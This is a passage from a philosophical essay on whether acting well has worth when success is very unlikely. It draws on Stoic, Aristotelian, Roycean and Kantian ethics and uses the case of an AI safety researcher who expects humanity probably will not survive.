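Brennan argues that such a want would be useless. He makes a view built on Inwood's more definite, then considers two places the proviso could go. If it stands outside the want, the person is only predicting that she would want something under certain conditions. I may predict that I would want my leg amputated if a mad dog bit it and gave me gangrene, but that prediction doesn't move me to amputate it now. If the proviso is part of what she wants, the trouble is that the Stoics believe everything happens by God's will. "I will be healthy unless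 God wills otherwise" must then be true whether she eats or starves, and so must "I will be ill unless God wills otherwise", so wanting either gives her no reason to eat.

His alternative separates what the person wants from what she expects. She wants unconditionally to be healthy, and she believes that she will be healthy unless something prevents it. If she falls ill, she gives up the want and adjusts to what has happened, which is easier because she never told herself that she was certain to stay healthy.

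The ancient evidence is mixed. The late anthologist Stobaeus reports that nothing happens to the wise man against his desire or impulse, because he has a reservation about everything. This seems to favour Inwood. Brennan answers that the wise man changes his wants so quickly that nothing conflicts with those he has at the moment. Seneca fits Brennan's account much better. He says that things go as the wise man thought, though not always as he wished, and that failure hurts less if one has not promised oneself success. If the wise man's wants could not fail, there would seem to be no pain to reduce.

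Brennan's version is also the only one that a person with a likely-lost cause can use. If the researcher wants humanity to survive unless something prevents it, she gets what she wants in all 100,000 of her possible futures, including the 94,999 in which everyone dies, so she would have no reason to prefer a good project to a bad one. On Brennan's account, she simply wants humanity to survive and believes that it probably won't. Seneca's examples fit her if the expectation is reversed, since he expects to sail and allows for a storm, while she expects to fail and allows for success. Her forecast is separate from what she wants, so she can make it as gloomy as the evidence requires and still want the same thing.

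### Probably lost and certainly lost

Epictetus quotes a remark by Chrysippus that applies directly to her situation. Chrysippus says that as long as he can't see what will follow, he holds to whatever is better suited to getting the things that accord with nature, because God made him to select them. But if he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would even have an impulse towards being ill, just as a foot with a mind would have an impulse to get muddy.

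Chrysippus distinguishes cases only by whether the outcome is known, so a 5% chance of survival counts the same as a 90% chance. He would tell both of the colleagues in the first section to go on selecting survival. Brennan adds that until there is some special sign of what God wants, it would be wrong to do anything except pursue one's health.

By Stoic standards, a person should change her attitude to an outcome only once she knows for certain that it will happen. The Stoic wise man accepts as true only what he can't be wrong about, so according to Brennan he won't even agree that he will be healthy tomorrow. He learns that he was fated to be ill by waking up ill. Even a 99.9% forecast falls short of this standard, and someone who announces that humanity is certainly doomed is claiming to know something that she doesn't. Only a catastrophe that had already begun and plainly couldn't be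 stopped would meet it.

This helps the researcher avoid treating "very unlikely" as "impossible", which is easy to do when tired. It doesn't help her decide how much of her life to spend on the attempt. Chances of one in 20 and one in 20 billion are both unclear in Chrysippus's sense, but a parent choosing between two treatments for a sick child would want to know which treatment had which chance. The Stoics did sometimes argue from what it is reasonable to expect. In an example of Brennan's, it is reasonable to think that I will be alive tomorrow, so it is reasonable to eat dinner tonight. A researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival can't say that it is reasonable to think humanity will survive. She has to argue that her work is worth doing although it will probably fail, as a patient with a 5% chance of recovery might argue for taking a treatment.

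The other half of the remark is harder to accept. Applied to extinction, it implies that someone who knew extinction was coming should want it to come. I can see why she should stop trying to prevent it, since she could spend the remaining time better, for example with her children. But it doesn't follow that she should want them to die. Chrysippus could conclude this because he thought a wise God had chosen whatever was about to happen, and a person who doesn't believe that has no reason to agree with him.

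His belief in fate exposed him to another objection, which the ancients called the idle argument. Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*) presents it as advice to a sick man. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. People make the same argument about AI when they say that we are either doomed or not, so safety research is a waste of time.

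Chrysippus answered that fate often settles an outcome together with the steps that lead to it, so an outcome can be fixed in advance and still depend on what people do. It can't be fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Nor can it be fated that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Chrysippus accepted that some events are simpler, such as Socrates dying on a particular day whatever he does. The mistake in the idle argument is to treat every event as simple in this way.

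Chrysippus's answer is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the Stoic God. If humanity survives, it may well be because of research and laws that people produced when they thought they would fail. But his answer gives a stronger reason for the field's work than for any one researcher's. By her own estimate, she makes the difference to whether humanity survives in only one of 100,000 futures. Chrysippus has shown that this one future is enough to defeat the idle argument, but she would need a separate argument to show that it is worth a career.

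Chrysippus held that a thing can be possible even if it never happens. Plutarch objects in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* that this conflicts with the Stoic view of fate, since if nothing can override fate, whatever fate rules out is impossible. The researcher doesn't have to settle this dispute. She doesn't know which future she is in, so she has to decide what to do as if several were open.

### Helvidius Priscus and the man who wouldn't deliberate

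The senator Helvidius Priscus knew more about his prospects than Chrysippus's patient did. He insisted on speaking in the senate even though the emperor Vespasian had just threatened to kill him and he had little hope of winning. Vespasian later condemned him to death. According to a note in Higginson's translation of Epictetus, which cites Suetonius, the emperor did so reluctantly and tried too late to stop the execution. By Antipater's formula, Helvidius had already succeeded when he insisted on speaking.

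Epictetus uses the purple stripe to give two answers about what good Helvidius did. Purple is beautiful in itself, and it is an example to the rest. The second answer is about results, and it assumes that people will be left to follow the example. If a researcher objects to a dangerous release and everyone dies a month later, only the first answer applies. Epictetus also remarks that Vespasian would never have bothered to keep out a man who was going to sit like a statue or say what the emperor wanted to hear. Helvidius must therefore have had some power to cause trouble, so his cause, though likely lost, was perhaps not hopeless.

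Agrippinus, another man in the same chapter, goes further. Florus is wondering whether to perform in one of Nero's shows, since he may be beheaded if he refuses. Agrippinus tells him to go. When Florus asks why he isn't going himself, Agrippinus answers that he doesn't even deliberate about it. He agrees that life is preferable to death and pleasure to pain, but he thinks that a person who begins to calculate the worth of external things has nearly forgotten who he is.

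This is a sensible policy towards threats and bribes. If a company offers a researcher a bonus to sign a false safety report, she is right not to work out how much good she could do with the money. But the policy would work very badly for choosing research projects. She has to estimate what each project might achieve, and if she refused to on principle, she would stick with her first idea.

Epictetus did not think that everyone should act like Helvidius. When a lion approaches, the bull knows that he is the one to stand in front of the herd. People also have to know what they are capable of, and that takes training. Epictetus never expects to be better than Socrates, but he says that having no hope of reaching the highest level is no reason to stop trying. He is talking about becoming a better person, where any progress counts, whereas a very good rescue attempt can still save nobody.

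### If extinction is not an evil

The researcher's biggest difficulty with Stoicism is still that it does not count human extinction as an evil. For a Stoic, the deaths of 8 billion people are at most the loss of many preferred indifferents. Epictetus even uses a target to make the point. Just as nobody sets up a target in order to miss it, he says, "nothing that is bad by nature comes into being in the universe" (translation quoted in Sadler's *A Curious Passage From Epictetus' Enchiridion*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* explains that a Stoic should wholly accept the fate of the world as God's work, which would have to include human extinction.

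The Stoics still held that people should not neglect the future. Cato notes that we think it wicked and inhuman for anyone to say he doesn't care if the whole world burns after his death, and infers that we must look after the interests of posterity for their own sake. A Stoic could therefore work on AI safety with complete dedication, but she would be working to prevent something that would not be bad according to her own theory.

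She might argue, to avoid this result, that extinction would end virtue, which every Stoic considers good. I think this fails, because for a Stoic only vice is evil, and an empty planet has no vice. Cato also says that the value of virtue depends on its kind, not its quantity, so it isn't clear that another million years of good people would be better than none.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises the objection in *The Cosmopolitan Tradition* (2019), using ordinary cases of suffering. She asks why a Stoic should think that people are owed material help if hunger and sickness can't really harm them. The same view makes it hard to explain why torture or slavery wrongs its victims, yet the Stoics thought that justice forbids cruelty. If torture does harm its victims, then things outside a person's control affect how well her life goes, and the same must be true of hunger.

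Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that grief and fear contain judgments about what matters. The Stoics thought these judgments were false, because grief treats the loss of an external thing as an evil, but Nussbaum thinks they are often true. A mother who grieves for her child is right that the child was important and is gone. By the same reasoning, a researcher's horror at what she expects can be accurate, much as Menges and Altehenger say of despair.

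An ancient Stoic could answer that torture is wrong because the torturer's cruelty is a vice and therefore an evil. This explains why nobody should torture people, but it wrongly denies that the victim's suffering is also an evil. If reckless engineers build an AI that kills everyone, the Stoic can call their recklessness evil but not the deaths. If an asteroid kills everyone instead, then on this view nothing evil has happened. I don't think a person who works to prevent human extinction can believe that extinction itself would not be an evil.

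The modern philosopher Lawrence Becker offered a better answer by rebuilding Stoic ethics without assuming a benevolent universe. He replaced the old instruction to follow nature with an instruction to follow the facts. He defined virtue as the perfection of a person's ability to act, which means fitting her goals together and pursuing them well given everything she can find out. Those goals can include the welfare of other people, and Becker thought that a Stoic could love them deeply and mourn them. Since his Stoic doesn't believe that everything happens for the best, she can say that extinction would be terrible for the people who die and would destroy nearly everything she has worked for. She still ranks acting well above any other goal and judges her conduct by how she aimed.

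This answers most of Nussbaum's objection, largely by accepting it. The researcher can judge her work by the archer's standard and still agree with everyone else that the outcome she is trying to prevent would be dreadful. But she gives up the guarantee that attracted frightened people to Epictetus. He could promise that a person who judged and chose well would never be miserable, because nothing she could lose was good. If the people she might lose matter as much as she thinks, she may judge and choose well and still be miserable.

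## Virtue without Stoicism: courage, loyalty and standing for the good

Aristotle, who wrote before Stoicism began, never offered that guarantee. He thought that virtue was the largest part of a happy life but that a person also needs friends, health and some luck. Later philosophers who reject most of his theory still hold that acting well has worth of its own and that success matters too. It is hard to say where the worth of a failed attempt comes from, and whether that worth should affect what a person attempts.

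### A protest or a career at a desk

Suppose the researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 5% works at a small institute with access to an AI company's models. The company is about to train a system she considers far too dangerous. She could stand outside its offices with a sign and tell the waiting reporters what she believes. She is confident that her protest wouldn't delay the training or change the mind of anyone with a say in it. The company would also withdraw her access.

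Alternatively, she could keep quiet and spend the rest of her career on methods for detecting when a model conceals its reasoning. Hardly anyone outside her field would hear of this work, and she thinks it has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether humanity survives. By that estimate, the research would save 80,000 lives in expectation and the protest would save none. Yet many people would admire the protester more.

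In her guest post *When to Be a Hero*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2025) asks how American academics should respond to their government's treatment of universities. One commenter raised a similar choice, in which a well-connected professor could either publish a blistering newspaper article about the treatment of international students or take an official to dinner and argue for the students in the administration's own terms. The article would look more heroic, but it would rule out the dinner, which seemed more likely to help. Harman agreed that the dinner could be worth having, and said it would be a heroic feat if it changed the policy. But she also holds that telling the truth about what is going on is always worth doing, even when there is some reason to think it could hurt. On her view, the protest has a value that the sum of expected lives leaves out, though she doesn't say how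 large it is.

### Courage when there is little hope

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a brave person faces frightening things "because it is noble to do so". "Noble" translates *kalon*, which also means fine or beautiful and applies to conduct that deserves admiration for itself. He argues that courage is a settled way of handling fear and confidence, midway between cowardice and rashness. A person has it when she fears the right things to the right degree and stands firm for the right reason. None of these conditions depends on the result, so a soldier who holds his position and dies in a defeat can be as brave as one who wins.

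Aristotle also lists optimism among the states that people mistake for courage. Men who have won many fights are confident because they expect to win again, and they run when things go badly. Professional soldiers fight well while their experience gives them an advantage, but they are the first to flee when the enemy outnumbers them. A safety researcher who has always expected her field to succeed does not yet know how she would behave without that expectation.

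Aristotle did not think every hopeless situation gives scope for courage. In the strict sense, people show it where they can fight back or where death is noble, and he thought drowning offered neither. A brave man on a sinking ship stays calm, but he has given up hope of rescue and hates to die that way, unlike Epictetus's passenger, who has no complaint.

Courage is painful too. Aristotle compares the brave man to a boxer, who wants the crown and the honours but takes blows so painful that they hide the pleasure of what he is fighting for. The better and happier a man is, the more it pains him to die, because he knows how much he is giving up. On this view, a researcher who loves her life and her children will find it harder to face what she expects than someone with little to lose, and this is not a defect in her.

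In the first book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explains why virtue can't guarantee happiness. Many fine acts need money, friends or political power, as a generous man needs something to give. Misfortune can also spoil a good life. Nobody would call Priam happy, he says, because the king of Troy prospered until old age and then lost his sons and his city in a war. But Aristotle thinks a good man will never become wretched, since he will never do anything hateful. He will make the best of his circumstances, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the leather he has. This is more modest than the Stoic claim that virtue is enough for happiness, and easier to believe of someone who expects to lose everyone she knows.

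Admiring noble defeats could easily encourage pointless ones. Aristotle's safeguard is practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a particular case. He explains in the sixth book that virtue of character gives a person the right aim, but that they need practical wisdom to see how to achieve it. He compares someone who has a naturally good disposition but lacks this wisdom to a strong man who can't see and falls harder because of his strength. He also says that rash people are eager for danger beforehand but hang back when it comes.

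These are reasons for the researcher to continue her technical work. She wants people to survive. Aristotle says that people who are deliberating drop a plan when they find that it is impossible, but hers still has one chance in 100,000. Giving up her access for a protest that she knows will achieve nothing would be rash, or close to it. If the technical work had no chance at all, the protest might be the finest thing she could still do. But the technical work puts her in no danger, so by Aristotle's strict standard it would require patience more than courage.

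### Work that is complete while it goes on

On the first page of the *Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products outlasting the activity, such as the health produced by medicine or the ship produced by shipbuilding. He says that when an activity has a separate product, the product is better than the activity. This is a problem for a safety researcher who expects no product. In the tenth book, however, he describes activities that don't need a product. Seeing, for example, is complete at every moment, unlike building a temple, which is incomplete until the temple stands.

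Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has given this distinction a modern use. He borrows two terms from linguistics, calling an activity "telic" if it aims at an end point, like walking home, and "atelic" if it doesn't, like going for a walk. In Next Big Idea Club's *Life Is Hard*, Setiya points out that the fulfilment of a telic activity is always in the future or the past, and that by succeeding, a person ends the activity that gave her life meaning. He therefore advises people to find meaning in some atelic activities as well. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he gives the example of spending time with friends, which one can't complete.

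Setiya's advice was for people in middle age who finish one project only to need another. His argument also applies to a person with the opposite problem, whose cause is probably lost. If she fails, she gets none of the value that lies in the end point of her work, but she already has whatever value lies in doing it. Setiya himself applies the idea to politics, telling an interviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘positive thinking’* that protesters are not sure they will make a difference, but there is value in standing up against injustice "even if we fail". He also warns against seeing one's life as a story about one great project, because a person who fails at it will tend to see herself as a failure, when in fact something in her life went wrong.

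The comparison with a walk is imperfect, because a walk is pleasant wherever it leads, whereas nobody would have a reason to try to prevent a catastrophe if catastrophes were harmless. A researcher who valued only the daily pleasure of solving problems could get it from chess. Setiya accepts that results matter, so the atelic description of the researcher's work has to mention the people it is for. She looks after them every working day, as a nurse looks after a dying patient, whether or not her work saves them in the end.

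Described this way, her days have a point even if the work fails. But so would a day of protest, so the distinction doesn't help her choose between them. Setiya advises people who feel hopeless to ask what they can realistically hope for and do about it, and that question mildly favours desk work over protest.

### Being for the good when one can't bring it about

In *Symbolic Value* (1997), the philosopher Robert Adams makes a better case for the protest. He discusses an incident from 17 June 1940, when Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a theologian and a leading opponent of Hitler in the German Protestant church, was sitting in a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge. A loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered, and people at the other tables jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge, who was dazed, to raise his arm too. He said later that they would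 now have to take risks for very different things, but not over that salute. He was giving up public protest for secret conspiracy, and the Nazis eventually executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler.

Adams admires Bonhoeffer and doesn't claim that he ought to have acted differently, but Adams would like the story better without the salute. He thinks refusing would also have been admirable, and he asks why, since it would have been dangerous and probably done no good.

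Adams openly assumes that it is morally good to be for what is good and against what is bad, whether or not one has any effect, and that moral goodness has more than instrumental value. He then argues that people can take sides on large matters only through symbols such as words and gestures. Without symbols, a dog can like gentle treatment but can't be in favour of gentleness in general. Someone who suppresses every outward sign of her convictions may also begin to wonder whether she still has them. So openly taking a side can be good because of what it expresses, apart from anything it causes. Adams adds that honesty alone doesn't explain this, because most of the lies Bonhoeffer told as a conspirator are much easier to accept than the salute.

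He thinks such acts matter most to people who are helpless. He complains that most modern ethical theories offer them nothing, although everyone is helpless at the beginning and end of life, and about most of what happens in between. When a friend is ill, most people can't do much about his health, but they send flowers. The flowers may cheer him up, but only because he is glad that his friends are for him.

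Adams still thinks that if someone has a realistic chance of bringing about a great good or preventing a great evil, love for the good should usually move her to do that instead of making a purely symbolic gesture. If Bonhoeffer could have ensured the regime's overthrow by pretending to be a Nazi, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible. If resistance within Germany was hopeless, refusing might have been the best way left to oppose Nazism. Adams suspects that resistance was closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe. But he doesn't conclude that Bonhoeffer should have refused, because a secret struggle is also a way of being against an evil regime, even for someone who knows that it will fail. He leaves the choice between open refusal and secret struggle to a person's vocation.

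For the researcher, much depends on whether one chance in 100,000 counts as realistic, and Adams gives no figure. People ignore chances of that size in daily life, but those are not usually chances to save 8 billion lives. A person who cared about those lives would hardly give up such a chance to make a gesture. His view therefore favours doing the research, provided that she tells at least her friends and colleagues what she thinks, so that her opposition stays real.

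Adams disagrees with the consequentialist if the chance is much smaller, say one in 100 billion. The expected gain from the technical work is then 0.08 of a life. This is still more than nothing, so someone who counts only expected lives has to prefer the technical work to the protest, whereas Adams could tell her to protest. A person who accepts his argument has a reason to act that she can't express in expected lives.

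In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) asks about protests that have no reasonable hope of ending an injustice, preventing the next one or touching anyone's conscience. He finds that people disagree sharply about them. Some say that one can't stand silently by, while others think it foolish to take a risk that helps nobody. Hill says the critics' position is easy to understand. They are consequentialists about speech, as about everything else, so they think morality never requires a risk unless good is likely to come of it. The protesters' premises are harder to identify.

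Besides the reasons Adams gives, there are reasons that come from belonging to a group. If a member's silence normally counts as acceptance, and she has reason not to be counted as accepting a grave wrong, she has reason to speak even if nobody will listen. People who marched against the Iraq War used the slogan "Not in Our Name". LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023) points out that the slogan would have made sense whatever justification the government had given for the war. The researcher has a reason of this kind if her institute's cooperation makes the company look careful. She might satisfy it by signing a public letter, without giving up her access.

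### Loyalty to a lost cause

Adams's protester acts once and may act alone. The American philosopher Josiah Royce was more interested in people who spend their lives working with others for something they will never see. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), he defines loyalty as "the willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause", which requires more than strong feeling. One of his examples is a ship's captain who, after a disaster, works steadily to save the ship and the people on board until there is nothing more he can do.

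Royce argues that nobody is born with a plan of life. By nature a person has only conflicting impulses, and society suggests more plans than she could follow. She acquires a will of her own by committing to a cause she shares with other people. Loyalty is therefore good for the loyal person even if her cause is bad, so Royce also needs a way to tell good causes from bad ones.

Royce judges causes by what he calls "loyalty to loyalty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004) explains that a cause is good so far as it helps other people to be loyal to their own causes, and evil so far as it destroys their loyalties. Preventing human extinction easily passes this test. The Confederacy fails it, which matters because Royce's American readers would have taken "the lost cause" as a reference to the romantic myth of the slaveholding South.

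Royce thought that loyalty reaches its highest level only through grief, and wrote that "Man's extremity is loyalty's opportunity". His examples include the Irish and the Poles, who had lost their independence, and the prophets of Israel, who built a religion on the memory of a lost kingdom. He argues that when a cause has lost in the visible world, nothing its followers can do now is enough for it, so they plan for the distant future and work all the harder. Their grief gives them a sense of what is needed, and they imagine a future they can work towards.

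But Royce's lost causes leave room for hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he meant causes that nobody can fulfil within the lifetime of the community that serves them, such as the full attainment of truth. Poland regained its independence ten years after his book appeared, which was possible because there were still Poles. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to take up the cause again, so the hope Royce offers the defeated would be useless to the researcher. He can still encourage her while she works, because the cause is not yet lost.

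His insistence on practical service still applies. A loyal person asks what her cause needs, and a protest that changes nothing doesn't help it, so he would have our researcher do her research instead. He also says that loyalty depends on leaders and symbols, so a protest that strengthened other people's resolve would serve the cause. Harman adds that people have strong reasons to join a collective effort that can make a difference, even if their own contribution almost certainly makes none, because they can be a joint cause of a good change. In practice, few protesters can be as sure as our researcher that their protest will achieve nothing.

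### The charge of self-regard

Hill mentions the suspicion that people who make futile protests simply want to be, or to appear, morally "pure". Some defenders of such protests encourage this suspicion. Nall (2013) argues in *Virtue over Victory* that a good person would defy an unjust order even if no change were possible in her lifetime, and that moral decisions have "at least as much to do with defining ourselves" as with helping others. Aristotle's ninth book is even more open to the suspicion. Aristotle says that when a good man gives up his money for a friend, the friend gets the money, but the man gets something better, the nobility of the act. It seems grotesque for a researcher to think about her own nobility when 8 billion people may be about to die.

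Adams agrees that it would be selfish always to put the symbolic value of one's life ahead of results, but he holds that this value also concerns other people. People who only used one another would care only about the consequences of each other's acts. Friends and partners also care what the other person is for and against, because it affects whether they can be allies.

The example of the friend in the sickbed shows when the charge of self-regard does apply. He is glad of the flowers because his friends care about him, and he would have less reason to be glad if they had sent them in order to feel kind. Similarly, a researcher is objectionably self-regarding if she works for other people's survival in order to become a better person, but not if she aims at their survival and becomes a better person as a result. Royce's loyal person is not self-regarding in this way, since she believes that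 her cause would keep its value even if she died.

She can test her motives by asking how she would feel if someone else did the job. Aristotle says that a good man will sometimes leave a fine deed to his friend, when it is finer to help the friend do it than to do it himself. If a stranger's method made everyone safe and the researcher's own work unnecessary, and she was mainly disappointed, she cared more about her own role than about everyone's safety. Vanity is a more obvious temptation for the protester, because reporters are watching her, but a person can also be vain about working in obscurity.

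### Caring whether one succeeds

A different worry is that if courage and loyalty have worth whatever happens, the researcher might become too comfortable with failure and decide that a brave attempt is enough. But nobody who felt this way about other people's lives would be virtuous. A father who looked all night for his lost child and didn't find her would not be virtuous if he went home content because he had searched so well.

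Adams's own premises support the objection. He says loving the good gives people plenty of reason to care about the consequences of what they do. He also warns that a symbolic act can lose its expressive value if it too greatly harms the things the person meant to stand up for. For example, if a researcher's protest led her company to disband its safety team, it would have been a poor way to show her concern for safety.

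The best reply is that the father should be judged like the surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless operation. He had to want to find his child and to search as hard as he could, but not to succeed. His search was worth making because the child mattered, even though he failed to find her. Plutarch's complaint that the Stoics argued in a circle does not apply here, because on this view the child's life, like humanity's survival, was already good before anyone tried to save it.

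This reply requires the researcher to keep checking whether her work helps. If her detection methods turn out to be useless and she carries on because it is noble to persevere, she is no longer acting for the people those methods were supposed to protect, and by both Aristotle's and Royce's standards she is merely being stubborn.

The value of the protester's courage is also limited. It is good to care properly about 8 billion lives, but that caring is worth very little compared with the lives themselves. Nobody would welcome a catastrophe because of the bravery it brought out in people. A real chance of preventing the catastrophe therefore matters far more than the protester's integrity, but when there is no such chance, she can reasonably decide what to do on the basis of integrity.

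None of these arguments shows that the researcher would do wrong if she chose neither protest nor desk work and instead went to live quietly by the sea. Harman thinks that a person should sometimes act heroically, given all the reasons she has, even though declining would violate no duty. Her phrase for this is "I don't have to do this, but I should".

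## Duty: being bound to try without expecting success

Harman's phrase leaves the researcher free to stop, but if she has a duty to continue, moving to the sea would be wrong even though her work would probably have failed. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of how a duty could hold however unlikely success is. He also worried about what hopelessness does to people who accept such a duty.

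### A will that achieves nothing

A person has a good will, in Kant's sense, when she chooses to do what is right because it is right. *Good Will and Consequences* quotes an older translation of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which Kant imagines that bad luck or a "step-motherly nature" leaves such a will unable to achieve anything. He says it would still shine like a jewel. Its usefulness is only the setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle and attracts the attention of people who are not yet experts.

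Kant adds that a person with a good will uses every means in her control, rather than merely wishing. A researcher who only hopes for the best and spends her days reading about doom therefore doesn't have a good will. It's not obvious how much effort is enough, since she could nearly always have worked one more evening. So she could still feel guilty about not trying hard enough, even though Kant's view frees her from guilt about the result.

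So far this resembles the Stoic archer, but Kant disagrees with the Stoics about the value of the target. He thought the best possible world would combine virtue with happiness, and that nobody can or should give up wanting to be happy. A person only has to set that wish aside when working out what duty requires. A Kantian can therefore say that the deaths of 8 billion people would be a terrible loss.

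In the jewel passage, Kant explains how to judge someone who tried and failed. He doesn't show that the researcher had a duty to try to prevent extinction, since she could have been a nurse with an equally good will. He comes closer to showing this in a later essay.

### Mendelssohn and the stone of Sisyphus

The philosopher Moses Mendelssohn believed that individuals improve but humanity as a whole does not. He thought it takes a few steps forward and soon slides back twice as fast. Kant (1793), in *On the Common Saying*, compares this pattern to the stone of Sisyphus and says that a tragedy repeated for ever turns into a farce.

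His reply is mainly about the burden of proof. He says he has a duty to influence later generations so that they become better, and that he needn't prove they will. Doubts drawn from history would release him only if they amounted to certainty. He borrows terms from the law of debt, calling the duty *liquidum*, a settled claim, and the advice not to attempt the impracticable *illiquidum*, because it rests on a guess. A debtor can't refuse to pay a fixed sum on the grounds that he might turn out to be owed money.

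Kant adds that past failure doesn't justify giving up even a technical goal such as balloon flight, which had first carried people ten years before he wrote. It justifies giving up a moral goal even less, because pursuing that goal is a duty as long as it is not "demonstratively impossible". By this standard even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, so the researcher's 5% chance is ample. Møller (2021), in *Kant on Non-Linear Progress*, also reads Kant as requiring only that success be possible, even if the chance is very slim.

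The argument fits AI less well in its timing. Møller points out that Kant gives humanity an indefinite period in which to progress, with each generation handing the duty on to the next. Kant assumes that setbacks only ever interrupt progress, but extinction would end it. A slim chance of success may become quite a good one if every generation can try again, but the researcher's field may get only one try. Kant also says that the thought of better times cheers us even though we'll be long dead when others harvest what we have sown, whereas the researcher thinks there will probably be nobody to harvest it.

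Kant expected progress toward peace to come mostly from nature or providence. He thought that wars would become so expensive that the people who paid for them would get a say in whether to start them, and that states would eventually have to accept a common law. An AI safety researcher might similarly hope that a few narrow escapes will frighten governments into an agreement on AI. But she also has to consider that humanity might not recover from the first real disaster.

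Scholars dispute whether Kant was entitled to his optimism. Paul Guyer argues that Kant's own theory of freedom commits him to Mendelssohn's view, and Merritt replies to Guyer in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*. The dispute matters less to the researcher than it would to Kant, because she is trying to keep humanity alive, and a humanity that kept sliding back would still exist.

A bigger gap for her is how to act on the duty. *Duty, nature, right*, a study of the same essay, finds that Kant insists on the duty but has no conclusive answer about how individuals might fulfil it. Even if he is right about the duty, she still has to decide whether it calls for safety research, politics or teaching children.

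### One guess at a five-digit lock

"Ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Kant accepts a version of it when he says that we could have no duty to aim at an effect that is impossible in experience. The principle doesn't show that a researcher who can't save humanity has no duty to go on working, because she may be unable to succeed but still able to try.

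Suppose a child has locked himself in a bank vault and is running out of air. The lock takes a five-digit code, and a passer-by who doesn't know it has time for one guess. Her chance of saving him is one in 100,000, the same as the researcher's chance of deciding whether humanity survives. She lacks the ability to open the vault, so she has no duty to open it. But she can type five digits, and it would be shabby to walk away because the odds were poor.

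The same principle counts against Harry's "heroic responsibility" as an account of duty. By his standard, the passer-by would be at fault whenever she guessed wrong.

Several things could release her from trying. If she knows the keypad has no power, she has no duty to type, though she might stay and talk to the child through the door. If she would lose a hand by guessing wrong, most people would say she needn't guess at odds of one in 100,000, though they might hesitate at one in two. If a locksmith is within earshot, she should spend her minute shouting for him.

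Probability matters in the cases of the hand and the locksmith. A low chance of success doesn't by itself cancel a duty to try, but it reduces how much a person must sacrifice and makes it more likely that she has something better to do. These limits matter far more when trying takes a career than when it takes five keystrokes. Kant warns that all is lost if people treat the practical conditions for carrying out a moral law as conditions of the law itself. His warning is a reason to keep the aim when the odds are bad, but it doesn't determine how many years a person should spend on it.

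Duty and expected value can also conflict over how someone should use her time. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, one chance in 100,000 of saving the child has the same expected value as giving the charity five cents. Suppose the passer-by could instead use her minute to earn a dollar for the charity. If only expected lives counted, she should ignore the lock, but nearly everyone would find that monstrous, because the child needs her help now and nobody else can give it. The researcher doesn't face this conflict, because her work also has a very high expected value.

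Kant sometimes uses "ought implies can" in the opposite direction, inferring from a duty that its goal is possible. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argues that we have a duty to bring about a world in which people are as happy as they deserve to be. He infers that such a world must be possible, and that we may therefore accept whatever would make it possible. Andrew Chignell (2023), in *Demoralization and Hope*, doubts the inference from duty to possibility. He asks why we couldn't have a duty to pursue something that merely involves no contradiction, even if no one in the actual world could bring it about. He suggests that we may have to will a lost cause of this kind.

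If Chignell is right, a researcher who saw no route to survival might still have to aim at it. She would struggle to choose what to work on, because without any idea of how survival could come about, she couldn't tell which projects would be useful. But Chignell's doubt is a good corrective to Kant's argument. A researcher who concluded that humanity could be saved because she had a duty to help save it would be treating her duty as evidence about how AI systems behave.

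### The righteous man and the wide grave

Accepting a duty doesn't give a person the strength to carry it out. In section 87 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant describes a righteous man, such as Spinoza, who believes in neither God nor an afterlife. The man wants no reward and tries to do good. But deceit, violence and envy surround him, and the other good people he meets suffer poverty, disease and early death, as animals do, until "one wide grave engulfs them together", honest or not. Kant was writing about ordinary mortality, but the passage could describe what the researcher expects.

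Kant thinks the man must either give up his purpose as impossible or assume that a moral God exists. Even if he gives it up, he may not start lying and stealing. He loses only the aim of a world in which good people are happy and keeps every other duty, because doing one's duty "consists in the form of the earnest will" and does not depend on success.

Under this distinction, if the researcher learned for certain that humanity was about to die out, she would no longer have a duty to prevent it, but she would still have a duty not to deceive people or help the process along. However, Kant says in a footnote that if reason could be completely certain that our highest purpose was unattainable, it would regard the moral law itself as a deception. He thinks reason can never be certain of this.

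Chignell reads section 87 as a claim about psychology. People who see that their efforts make no difference become dejected, then lose the resolve to do what they still believe they should. Similarly, the researcher who can't start work on Monday hasn't found a mistake in her calculation. Since losing resolve is morally bad, they have a moral reason to hold on to whatever hope prevents it. Chignell also thinks that building one's life on a hope requires a firm commitment to the idea that people or powers in the actual world could bring about what one hopes for.

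Kant's own hope was that good people will finally be happy, and only God seemed powerful enough to bring that about. He therefore allows a person to commit herself to God's existence by *Glaube*, usually translated as faith or belief. Chignell explains *Glaube* as a voluntary commitment that someone may make on moral grounds when the evidence can't settle the question.

Another Kant scholar, Allen Wood, thinks this interpretation makes Kant's argument corrupt. He compares it to taking a bribe to believe that seven is not a prime number. Chignell replies that the commitment is open only to people who have no good evidence either way, and that they must drop it if it leads them to violate another duty or fails to sustain them. The reply is reasonable if Kant is right that evidence can't settle whether God exists. It wouldn't help a researcher who wanted to commit herself to a 50% chance of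 survival, because her 5% estimate is a forecast, and evidence bears on it.

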